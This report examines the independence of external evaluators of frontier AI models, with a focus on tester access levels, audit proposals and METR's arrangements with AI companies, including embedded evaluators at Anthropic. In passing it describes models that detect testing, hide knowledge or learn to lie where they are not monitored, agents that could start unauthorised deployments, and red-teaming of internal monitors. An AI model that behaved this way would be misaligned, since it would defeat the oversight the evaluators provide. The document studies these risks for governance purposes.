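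At Level 1, refusals probably don't explain the low score, because the helpful-only version has little reason to refuse and the filters are off. The tester can also read the model's written reasoning for signs that it is holding back, and can check whether the company removed virology from the training data, which would make ignorance more believable. But the tester sees only the answers the model writes. A better prompt might have produced better answers, and the tester couldn't tell a model that lacked the knowledge from one that hid it without revealing this in its reasoning.

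At Level 2, the tester can also see the probabilities behind each answer. Suppose the model writes the wrong answer on many questions but gives the right one a 15% chance. Someone who asked ten times would have about an 80% chance of seeing the right answer at least once, so the score of 20% understates the danger from a patient attacker who can recognise a good answer. The tester can also fine-tune the model on a few hundred related questions that don't reveal the test answers. If its score jumps to 70%, the model probably already had most of the knowledge, because so little training can hardly teach a whole field. If the score barely moves, the company's claim looks stronger.

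At Level 3, the tester can look for knowledge that doesn't appear in the model's output. For example, the tester can train a probe, a small program that reads the model's activations and might detect that the model represents the right answer internally while writing a wrong one. The tester can also read the company's full internal reports to see whether its staff got higher scores with other methods. Even this access can't prove that the model lacks the knowledge, since a probe can miss things or raise false alarms. Charnock and colleagues noted in January 2026 that the evidence for white-box testing comes from models with public parameters, and that outside evaluators had not yet tried it on a closed model.

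Deeper access matters more if a model can recognise a test and change its behaviour. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, warns that this ability undermines the kinds of assessment that both the AI Act and California's SB 53 rely on. A tester at Level 1 can do little about this if the model's written reasoning doesn't reveal it.

The three dimensions can make up for each other only to some extent. If a company can't spare 20 days, giving the tester word probabilities can partly make up for the lost time. But 500 pages of internal reports are little help to a tester who has only five days. Some hidden behaviours are very hard to find from outputs alone, even for a tester who has the whole training dataset. When resources are short, France's evaluation institute advises first working out which results would affect a decision, according to UK AISI.

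A drawback of allowing more time is that a company may keep changing a model during the 20 days, so the version tested may differ from the one on sale. Deeper access also gives testers more secrets to protect, and an evaluator who works for several companies could unintentionally pass what it learns from one to another. Charnock and colleagues nevertheless think Level 2 is clearly within reach today. OpenAI and Anthropic have already given the British and US institutes several versions of their safety filters and details such as filter scores and known weaknesses.

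Their matching of levels to the Code is less certain than the levels themselves. They based "best practice" partly on what companies have publicly reported doing, so the standard could fall if all companies gave testers less. Current practice doesn't consistently meet even their lowest level, as the one-week evaluations of Claude models in 2025 showed. They acknowledge these limits and add that following best practice or the state of the art may not be enough to comply with the Code.

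They suggest Level 1 for minor updates and low-risk models, Level 2 for significant jumps in ability, and Level 3 for large jumps where the release decision depends on the results. This is reasonable, but the company will usually be the one judging the size of the jump before the outside tester arrives. A company that underestimates its model would choose too low a level, giving the tester less chance of discovering the mistake.

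The Commission's powers for its own inspections match Level 3 and in some ways exceed it. When the rules for these inspections were still a draft, the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, welcomed access to parameters and infrastructure because some systemic risks don't show up through an ordinary interface.

### Auditing the company as well as the model

A tester with excellent access to one model can still miss what the company does with its other models. *Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 paper led by Brundage, proposes audits that cover the whole organisation as well as its products on sale. Auditors would use deep and secure access to confidential information to verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and to assess its systems and practices against relevant standards.

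Brundage led policy research and work on readiness for advanced AI at OpenAI. He now heads AVERI, a nonprofit that launched the same month to promote such audits, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The paper has authors from 28 institutions, including the evaluator Apollo Research, which could plausibly gain work if audits became routine. AVERI also endorsed the bill that became the Illinois audit law, although that law requires much less of an auditor than the paper does.

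Unlike Charnock's levels, which describe what a company gives a tester, the paper's four AI Assurance Levels describe how confident a reader can be in the result. Level 1 is close to the better outside evaluations that companies already arrange. The auditor examines particular systems for a limited time and has to accept much of what the company says without checking it. Levels 2 and 3 require more access to confidential information and less reliance on the company's word. At Level 4, the auditor checks continuously and uses methods that would work even if the company were trying to deceive it. Governments might want this much confidence before relying on an international agreement about AI.

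For example, a company might claim that it monitors all use of a powerful model by its own staff. An auditor at Level 1 could try out the monitoring system for two weeks and read the policy. With more access, the auditor could pick days at random, inspect the logs and interview the engineers who respond to alerts. At Level 4, the auditor would also need to establish that nobody had altered the logs or run a copy of the model somewhere the logs didn't cover. Much of the technology needed to do this doesn't exist in a practical form.

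Secure access can also protect the evaluator's secrets from the company. MINT Research discusses a pilot with AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons. Google DeepMind researchers wrote of the pilot that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The EU Code protects test data with a rule, but a technical barrier is better where it works, because the evaluator doesn't have to trust the company to follow the rule.

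*Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* addresses conflicts of interest by including independence among its eight principles for audits, along with clarity, rigour, access to information and continuous monitoring. It also calls for standardised terms of engagement, which would make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor. AEF-1's checklist does little to address this problem, because a checklist completed after one evaluation contains little information about the evaluators the company turned down. Standard terms still wouldn't stop a company from choosing an auditor for its reputation.

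### Where formal standards stand

Formal standards bodies work slowly and by consensus, which suits established products such as smoke alarms better than AI testing, where methods change every few months. In the United States, NIST has proposed a "zero draft" on the testing, evaluation, verification and validation of AI. A zero draft is an early text that NIST writes and gives to standards bodies as a starting point.

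NIST's outline describes a high-level framework to help organisations design tests for their own systems. NIST cites the rapid change in testing methods as a reason not to prescribe particular ones. It also expects to have no more influence over the eventual standard than an ordinary contributor to a national delegation at ISO/IEC, the international bodies that would develop it further. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, submitted comments in September 2025. A framework this general may help a company organise its testing, but it would be of little use to someone arguing that a particular tester was not independent enough of the company.

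ISO/IEC's strongest contribution to independence is its general vocabulary for conformity assessment, the checking of products and organisations against requirements. This vocabulary predates its AI standards and separates independence from impartiality. ISO/IEC 42001 later set requirements for how organisations manage AI, and ISO/IEC 42006 set requirements for the bodies that certify them. Certifiers must follow established rules on impartiality, but a certificate shows only that a company has a sound management system, not that anyone has tried to break its model. ISO/IEC's 42119 series on testing AI also includes a project on red teaming, but the series is about methods, so it seems unlikely to settle who counts as independent.

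European standardisation is no further along on this question. *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), reviews existing methods and practices for checking AI systems. It is a technical report, so it informs readers but sets no requirements. The Code keeps its role until a harmonised standard replaces it.

ISO/IEC's vocabulary spells out what independence means for assessments in general, and the EU Code, AEF-1 and the Forum's open letter do so for AI evaluations. Adan and colleagues also include freedom from undue influence by the organisations that provide testing infrastructure. The auditing proposal makes independence a principle, while the developers' report mostly treats it as a matter of using separate methods. The access levels cover what a tester receives, and NIST's outline and the European technical report cover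 how to test and assess. An evaluator could follow good practice on methods fully and still depend for its survival on the company whose model it tests.

The AI Office has started to look at what the Code's definition leaves open. It held a workshop on the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators and published a report, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The report isn't binding, but the AI Office will also read providers' explanations of whom they hired and why. If it rejects some of those explanations, its decisions could define "independent" more precisely than any of the voluntary documents does.

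## METR, a tester that takes no payment from AI companies

METR is a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It began as a team inside another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and became a separate organisation in December 2023. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have worked with METR on trial risk assessments, but METR has not accepted funding from any AI company. The EU Code does not specify how much of a provider's money makes an evaluator financially dependent. That question does not arise for METR because it takes none, but it still depends on the companies in other ways.

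### Donors, governments and conflict rules

METR gets most of its funding from donations. Its supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), The Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and UK AISI. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the EU's AI Office on assessing the risk of losing control of AI. METR can't accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction, which prevents executives from personally giving money that their companies may not.

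METR doesn't seem to be short of money. In its *Progress Report* (2025), which covered that autumn, it told donors that each of its three main lines of work could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026. By August 2026, according to its *Updates*, it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. It could therefore probably survive a quarrel with any one company.

METR also has a conflict-of-interest policy, under which it reduces conflicts where possible and discloses the rest in its reports. The government contract creates an unusual conflict, because the AI Office supervises the same companies that invite METR in. If the Commission wanted to appoint METR to inspect one of them, it would also have to consider METR's recent contracts with providers, which presumably include unpaid agreements.

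Unlike METR, Apollo Research generally asks for a fair market fee, because it wants evaluation to grow into an established industry. It refuses fees that depend on the result, and it doesn't take grants or investments from the companies it tests. Anyone at Apollo with a financial interest in a company stays out of that company's evaluation. These rules deal with the most obvious ways a fee could distort a finding, but Apollo may still want the company to hire it again. METR takes no payment, but it still needs companies to invite it back.

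### Ties that don't involve cash

AI companies give METR what it calls "significant free tokens". Tokens are the small chunks of text by which companies measure and bill the use of their models. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that an organisation accepting such a gift isn't financially independent. Gyges argues that METR could resell the tokens for many millions of dollars, but is sure it never would.

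The objection has some merit, but tokens are probably an easier problem to solve than early access. With $71 million in commitments, METR could buy extensive use of any model on sale, but it can get early access to an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. METR's *Evaluation reports* lists eleven evaluations from September 2024 to November 2025. METR did eight in partnership with the developer and three with no company involved. Those three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, which their Chinese developers let anyone download.

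Access also limits what METR's staff may say. METR tells them to comment on AI companies only from public information. Outside official communications, it asks them to avoid sweeping statements, such as that no company is close to a certain ability. These limits are reasonable, since an offhand remark could reveal an unreleased model, and METR uses animal codenames for such models even internally. But they also keep some of the people who know most about these companies from speaking freely about them.

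METR also has personal ties to AI companies. Gyges quotes its disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit, and suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly. The comparison is a bit harsh, since METR doesn't certify anyone's accounts, but the suggestion is still good because METR currently decides which of its own ties are worth disclosing.

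Critics also question METR's donors. Gyges traces $10 million of METR's funding through a RAND programme to Coefficient Giving, and says that this funder's main backers have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that METR was always the intended recipient but admits having no proof. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, complains more broadly that the same donors and people appear across the evaluation field. For example, METR board member Rajiv Dattani was previously a founding advisor at Transluce, another evaluator. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some evaluators have been attacked for their closeness to effective altruism, a movement whose donors have funded much of the work on AI risk.

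Such funding could bias METR in either direction. A donor with shares in Anthropic might prefer a mild report, while a donor who expects AI to cause a catastrophe might prefer an alarming one. Either preference would threaten METR's impartiality, even if no AI company had any control over METR.

METR also helps companies write their safety policies. If it later assessed whether one of those policies was adequate, it would partly be assessing its own advice.

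### Why METR said it was not an auditor

METR had very little power in its first work with AI companies. In a 2024 post, it wrote that it should not be considered to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude, and described the work as informal pilots or research collaborations. Non-disclosure agreements covered all of the work, so METR had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody formally expected the findings to affect a release. Its access was also too limited for a proper evaluation. With GPT-4, the testers couldn't fine-tune the model and never saw the version that OpenAI released. METR added that its priority was to develop methods that governments, companies or other evaluators could use, so it didn't need to become an auditor itself.

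METR's role has since grown. In October 2025 it published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models, and Anthropic shared unredacted drafts for the review (METR, 2025). Reviews like this test a company's argument as well as its model. In 2026 METR examined how OpenAI's agents behaved in the Hugging Face break-in, and its president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the US Senate. In October of that year, Anthropic began giving a METR team access close to an employee's.

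Some of this work is close to auditing, but an auditor needs a standard to check against. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies don't make structured claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify, and it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the tests of their alignment. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but was giving her own views. METR now has better access and more freedom to publish than when it said it was not an auditor, but her objection would apply even to an evaluator with complete access.

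### The pilot with four companies

From 16 February to 16 March 2026, METR assessed whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It assessed the four companies together, studied each one's internal use of AI as a whole, and didn't tie the work to the release of a particular model.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning. The companies also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company. After the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose, METR wrote a public report.

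METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is unusually open about the terms of its agreements with the companies, which gave them no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. This was an improvement on earlier arrangements, under which METR had to submit some of its reports for approval.

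A company could leave at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information, and METR would not tell the public. Apparently, it could do so even after reading METR's private report on it and disliking the findings. The published report names four companies, and readers can't know whether any others took part and then left. This makes the report a less reliable picture of the industry, since the companies with the worst results have the most reason to leave.

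The companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR disclosed a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admits was a subjective judgement. At the top of the report, METR states that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. This statement is useful because METR's reputation would suffer if it were false. But METR acknowledges that the companies removed several interesting details supporting its main claims, and that it didn't flag them.

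METR also admitted that its need for good working relationships had affected the project. That need was part of why it offered a silent exit and set "a relatively high bar" for which redactions it contested. METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. It says it sometimes left out an unflattering claim because the claim was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. A careful evaluator might drop such a claim anyway, but METR mentions only unflattering claims, and it would be more reassuring if it had applied the same rule to flattering ones.

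METR stands by its conclusions, which were uncomfortable for the companies. It found that their agents could plausibly start small unauthorised deployments, but not ones that would be hard to shut down. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), deep access let it state this limit without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. That seems to justify the concessions in a first attempt. The case for keeping silent exit weakens each time the companies repeat the exercise, because by then they know what they are agreeing to. METR wants future assessments to have clearer disclosure standards.

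### The evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic's next arrangement with METR for testing before a release was narrower. METR assessed how well Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research, under an unpaid agreement limited to that subject. Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published with their release on 1 September. Fable is for general use and has extra protections in areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

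METR could use the model through a programming interface, with the model's reasoning visible, for ten business days, half the time the EU Code suggests for most evaluations. It ran only a small number of its own tests, which METR (2026) describes as a complement to its main evidence. Most of that evidence came from Anthropic, which supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with a member of the team that tracks its AI research capabilities. METR also used its earlier work as background, especially the four-company report.

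This was a sensible use of ten days. METR had about 35 employees, by the figure Gyges cites, and would have struggled to run and check 212 benchmarks itself. A company's staff can also describe things benchmarks don't measure, such as whether a model has changed how they work. But METR's conclusion could be only as reliable as Anthropic's information. If Anthropic had set up 20 of the benchmarks badly, or forgotten an important internal result, a handful of outside tests might not have revealed it. The evaluation is best read as an informed second opinion on Anthropic's evidence, with some spot checks.

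METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the text that went into the system card. The sign-off should have stopped Anthropic from publishing anything under METR's name that METR disagreed with. Still, editing is a broader power than redaction, and readers who would often notice a blacked-out paragraph can't see a change from "likely" to "possible". Letting the company edit the summary is also hard to reconcile with AEF-1, under which the evaluator controls how it presents results.

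METR worked under the same publication terms on two later Claude models. METR (2026) said that its work on Opus 5.5 was not meant to verify whether Anthropic complied with any threshold in its policies. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) referred readers to a separate assessment of AI research at Anthropic, which drew on much more internal information. METR evidently considers the short evaluation before release weaker than that assessment.

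### From money to access

Companies' power over METR's publications hasn't declined steadily. In November 2025, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The four-company pilot dropped that requirement a few months later. But in October 2026, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which Anthropic had the right to veto or redact. The reviewers report that Anthropic made no redactions and that they changed none of their own conclusions. They had agreed to do the review before Anthropic announced its new approach to evaluators, and they expect different terms in future.

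METR took no money in any of these cases, so payment can't explain why the terms differed. Each time, METR needed something the company had, and the two negotiated over it. One reader commented under the pilot report that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That was probably true in early 2026. It may be less true now that companies have promised the White House an outside auditor or evaluator, though they can choose someone other than METR.

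A review from May 2026 is the strongest evidence that METR can use its independence. Anthropic had argued in a report that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low, and METR (2026) replied, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than before. One case can't rule out that METR softens other findings, and criticising an argument may offend a company less than calling its model dangerous. But this case counts against Gyges's view that METR was never meaningfully independent.

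METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it still depends on them for access to their models. If a company drops a paid tester, the tester loses both its fee and its access, whereas METR would lose only the access and could keep paying its staff to study public models and other companies. That should make it easier for METR to publish harsh findings. It would be easier still if several companies gave METR access that none of them could withdraw after seeing a draft.

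Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defines independence partly by whether the evaluator holds shares in the company or depends on it financially. METR does well on both points. Its main weakness is that it can't examine an unreleased model without the developer's permission, which a definition limited to financial ties would miss.

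## Evaluators with employee-level access at Anthropic

Until the autumn of 2026, METR's work on Anthropic's models relied mostly on what the company chose to send it. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access as its employees. This made them embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside the company they assess.

### Why testing before release is not enough

Most outside testing happens in the last few weeks before a model's release. METR put the main objection in the title of a January 2025 post, *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. A company's staff may use a new model to write code and run experiments for months before customers can use it. A model with that much access to the company's systems could do damage before any outsider has tested it.

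Tests of a finished model also miss how the company runs its internal safeguards. A tester who sends prompts through an interface can't tell whether anyone reads the alerts when an internal agent misbehaves, or whether engineers switch off a safeguard that slows them down. In March 2026 METR described how one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents. The attacks revealed several new vulnerabilities, which an ordinary test of a Claude model would probably have missed.

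Some models can also tell when someone is testing them, which is why Apollo Research wants evaluators to have white-box access. Training records could help evaluators too. Suppose a company corrects a model whenever it catches the model lying, and the number of lies it catches falls from 50 a week to two. The model may have become honest or learned to lie where the company doesn't look. It might give the same test answers either way, but someone who followed the whole training run might notice that the model was now lying about subjects the company wasn't checking. Part of METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* deals with training that hides evidence of worse behaviour.

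A company's own staff already have all this access, so anyone arguing for embedding evaluators also has to explain why outsiders should have it. Apollo Research points out that an independent evaluator can review sensitive material and report only the conclusion, which makes the company's claims more credible without revealing its secrets. Apollo also argues that detecting scheming, where a model secretly pursues its own aims, takes different skills from building a product, so one specialist group could serve several developers. Apollo accepts that developers know far more about their own training runs than outsiders can feasibly learn, and that pooling expertise works only if many companies allow such reviews. Apollo would presumably get some of this work, but its argument is still good.

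### Anthropic's commitment and its first evaluators

Dario Amodei made the commitment on 12 September 2026 in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he urged the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. In a passage that Gyges quotes, he proposed that every frontier company give "ongoing, employee-like access" to outside evaluators such as METR, who would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei called this access the key step in verifying any promise to slow down. He committed Anthropic to providing it at once, without waiting for other companies, and cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent.

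Six days later Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, which includes red teaming, alignment assessments and tests of safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of evaluation. These figures don't show how much Anthropic will pay Accenture, because they cover capacity in general and include Accenture's own investment.

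Anthropic will fund the evaluations directly. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic argued against this arrangement in its own announcement. Anthropic would prefer the money to come from a shared pool or from government, but neither source exists yet.

Anthropic and Accenture were already business partners. In December 2025 Anthropic announced a joint business group with Accenture, Claude training for about 30,000 Accenture staff, and a joint product for companies that want to adopt AI. Stanciuc adds that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

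METR's terms followed on 15 October. Anthropic gave the six evaluators company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can use internal tools and systems on almost the same terms as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what they publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but EconoTimes reports that it can require them to redact some sensitive findings.

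Anthropic said it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would therefore see this information and share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" with the public. Three weeks later, METR was able to share its main conclusions but not most of its best evidence.

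### What METR saw and concluded

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's development of new AI. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the access METR had. From 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal measurements from training, and time with researchers who could explain the numbers. This was more than METR had expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR didn't ask to use the unreleased models itself and wasn't given the chance to.

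Anthropic announced the employee-like access only two weeks before this period ended, so the assessment is probably a poor guide to what the six evaluators will be able to do with that access.

Brinsa singles out as useful the date when a model became available to most of Anthropic's employees. Outsiders can usually track a company's progress only by its release dates. If staff use a model for four months before its release, outsiders are four months behind, and if the company never releases it, they miss it. With the internal dates, METR could put released and unreleased models on the same timeline.

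Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic's models were probably getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had a year before. METR's researchers believed that help from AI explained much of the increase, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). The estimate covers tasks with clear goals, such as making a program run faster. It doesn't show that Anthropic has become twice as good at harder-to-measure work, such as deciding which research ideas to pursue.

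In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

For this review, METR read both the public version of Anthropic's August risk report and a private one. According to Brinsa, Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less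 than two".

Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its central estimate, but few readers would have guessed from it how close that estimate was to two. This is probably the best evidence so far for giving outsiders deep access. A tester with access only to the model couldn't have compared the two versions, and Anthropic's own staff had less reason to point out the difference in public.

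### Conclusions without most of the evidence

METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. In a statement that METR quotes, Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help competitors speed up.

The concern is reasonable, because if Anthropic has found ways to double its pace, the details could help its rivals do the same, and Amodei had just warned against a faster race. But the same reason could justify redacting almost any good evidence on this subject, since measurements that show how AI speeds up research may also give clues about how to copy it. Anthropic's power to redact is therefore likely to be broadest on the questions where the public most needs evidence.

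METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended significantly on that material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and said its descriptions covered every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. But METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

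The redactions matter less when any competent reader would reach the same conclusion from the evidence. In those cases, Apollo's idea of an outsider who reads secret material and reports only the conclusion works well. For example, METR can check the records and say whether Anthropic tested a model before giving it to staff. But METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure what to conclude from it.

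Suppose three measurements imply speed-ups of 1.4, 2 and 3. One expert might trust the middle figure, while another might ignore the lowest because it measures an outdated kind of work, and settle on 2.5. Readers who are told only "about two" can't see this disagreement or weigh the figures themselves, so they have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty. A second team with the same access could check the estimate without publishing any secrets. If it worked separately and also arrived at about two, METR's estimate would be much more convincing.

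Anthropic also had commercial reasons to care how the report read. Chan and Huamani note that the company was preparing a stock market listing that could be the largest ever. There is no public evidence that this affected the redactions, but the public can't check whether it did.

### Five conditions for embedding

On the day Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, the AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on embedding. More than 100 people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and, in a personal capacity, staff from METR and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks. They welcomed the companies' interest in embedding but set five minimum conditions:

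1. Evaluators are independent, keep full editorial control, and disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. No frontier AI company owns or governs them or does other significant business with them, and no payment depends on their findings.
2. The company embeds several organisations with expertise in different risks. It lets them reveal where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
3. Evaluators are open about their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board. They can publish their evidence, subject only to a time-limited redaction process that protects critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and public safety.
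4. The company doesn't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings. They have reasonable protection from lawsuits and can rely on their funding continuing.
5. Evaluators have the same access to systems, data, tools and offices as senior employees who do similar risk assessments. They can also talk to staff candidly and in private.

METR comes close to meeting the condition on independence. No AI company owns or pays it, and Brinsa reports that METR had sole control over its methods and conclusions in the November assessment. It receives free tokens and its staff have friends at AI companies, but it discloses these conflicts of interest.

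Accenture fails the same condition because it also earns money by helping other companies adopt Claude. One of its consultants might be recommending Claude to a bank while a colleague at Faculty discovers that Claude's safeguards don't work. Keeping the two teams apart wouldn't satisfy the letter, which rules out the business relationship itself. This conflict would be easy to miss under a test that looks only at financial dependence, such as the EU Code's. Even if Anthropic's entire $1 billion went to Accenture in fees, it would come to $200 million a year. Accenture could easily survive without that money, which is about 0.3% of its annual revenue of around $70 billion.

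Anthropic's case for Accenture is that the firm understands how companies use AI in practice. That understanding is a good reason to hire Accenture as a tester, since it may find problems that a research nonprofit would miss, but it doesn't show that the firm is independent.

Anthropic does fairly well on using several evaluators. It is also working with SecureBio and is in early discussions with other organisations, including Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. METR has also shown that it can disagree with Anthropic in public, as it did over the early warning threshold. The letter's signatories also want evaluators to compare conclusions, which requires at least two to study the same question.

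The record on transparency is mixed. METR published its assessment a week after its access period ended, and explained the terms. The reason Anthropic gave for the redactions could count as protecting intellectual property or public safety, but outsiders can't judge whether it needed to remove so much. The letter's time limit seems to apply to how long a company may spend on redactions, but it might be more useful to limit how long the redactions last. In two years, the details of Anthropic's 2026 research will probably be of little use to its rivals, and if the redactions expired, METR would know that others could eventually check its reasoning. Letting evaluators report directly to the board would help in the meantime, because directors could see evidence that the public can't.

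Accenture's transparency is harder to assess because Anthropic announced the partnership before settling many of the details. Anthropic noted that no standards existed yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report their findings.

METR is better protected from retaliation than Accenture because Anthropic can't stop the donations that pay METR's staff. Anthropic could cut Accenture's evaluation budget and also move the other work it gives Accenture to another firm. Pooled or government funding, which Anthropic prefers, would prevent only the budget cut.

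METR's October terms match the condition on access more closely than any other condition, since the signatories also use a company's own risk assessors as their benchmark. Deeper access makes an evaluator a more attractive target for hackers. METR reported in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models earlier in the year and had later probed its publicly accessible systems. It believes they didn't reach any sensitive information. Working on Anthropic's equipment should reduce this risk if confidential files stay there.

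### Gyges's objections and the replies

Gyges published *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* on 16 September, four days after Amodei's essay and a month before Anthropic announced METR's terms. Gyges argues that METR is not a meaningful check, mainly because it isn't independent enough, has too few staff, and Anthropic can take away any authority it has.

The last and most serious objection is that METR's evaluators have no power to act if they find that Anthropic has broken its own safety policy. They can't halt a training run or force anyone to hand over a document, and Anthropic can make them leave. The evaluators already know this, so Anthropic doesn't need to threaten them. The company can therefore get good publicity from having inspectors in the building without any risk that they will overrule it. Gyges goes further and argues that presenting METR as a meaningful check looks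 like an attempt to avoid real oversight.

Gyges also asks why Anthropic didn't sign an agreement that gave a professional auditor enforceable powers beyond the right to publish. Anthropic could do this without a new law. A contract could, for example, guarantee an evaluator access for two years and let an arbitrator settle disputes over redactions.

The objection about staffing also has some force. METR has about 35 employees, and Anthropic has thousands. The November assessment took 11 weeks and covered only one of the three subjects in METR's proposal for assessing loss of control. The others are what a company's internal incidents reveal about its models' alignment, and whether its internal agents could cause serious harm without anyone catching them. During those 11 weeks, METR also published evaluations of two new Claude models. Still, a few inspectors can be effective without watching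 everything if they choose what to examine and the company can't predict their choice. METR's recent fundraising should also let it hire more staff, although few people have the right skills.

Anthropic gives a partial reply in its announcement of the Accenture partnership. It accepts that the safety of its models remains its own responsibility, and claims only that embedded evaluators make its accountability "more verifiable". This claim is more modest than Amodei's comparison with banks and easier to defend, because an evaluator doesn't need the power to stop Anthropic to discover that its private estimate was closer to two than its public statement suggested.

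METR can also influence Anthropic by publishing its reviews, even without formal authority. After criticising Anthropic's February risk report, METR published its original review and an updated one, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report to match the changes it had described. Publication can work when a company cares about its reputation, but it would work less well on a company that didn't, or in a dispute where Anthropic had more to lose than the wording of a report.

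METR's embedding at Anthropic is also more public than some of its earlier work. In METR's pilot with four companies, a participant could leave without the public finding out. Now that Anthropic has announced METR's access, ending it would be hard to hide. The greater risk is probably that Anthropic gradually declines more of METR's requests, since nobody outside would notice unless METR reported it.

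Gyges's suspicion about Anthropic's motives is hard to prove, but voluntary evaluation could displace regulation even if everyone involved means well. A politician who hears that METR is already inside Anthropic may see less need for a law. The letter's signatories want companies to use embedded evaluators to complement broader oversight. Anthropic could show it agrees by supporting laws that give outside evaluators powers the company can't withdraw.

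### The comparison with bank supervisors

Amodei's comparison fits the working arrangements fairly well. In the United States, teams of government examiners monitor the largest banks year-round, read their internal records and talk to their staff. They learn things about how a bank operates that they couldn't learn from its annual accounts alone. Embedded evaluators could learn about an AI company in much the same way.

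METR has none of the legal powers that US bank examiners and their agencies have. Examiners can inspect all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and obstructing an examination can be a crime. Their agencies can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice, fine it, and remove its executives. A bank can't dismiss the examiners because it dislikes their findings.

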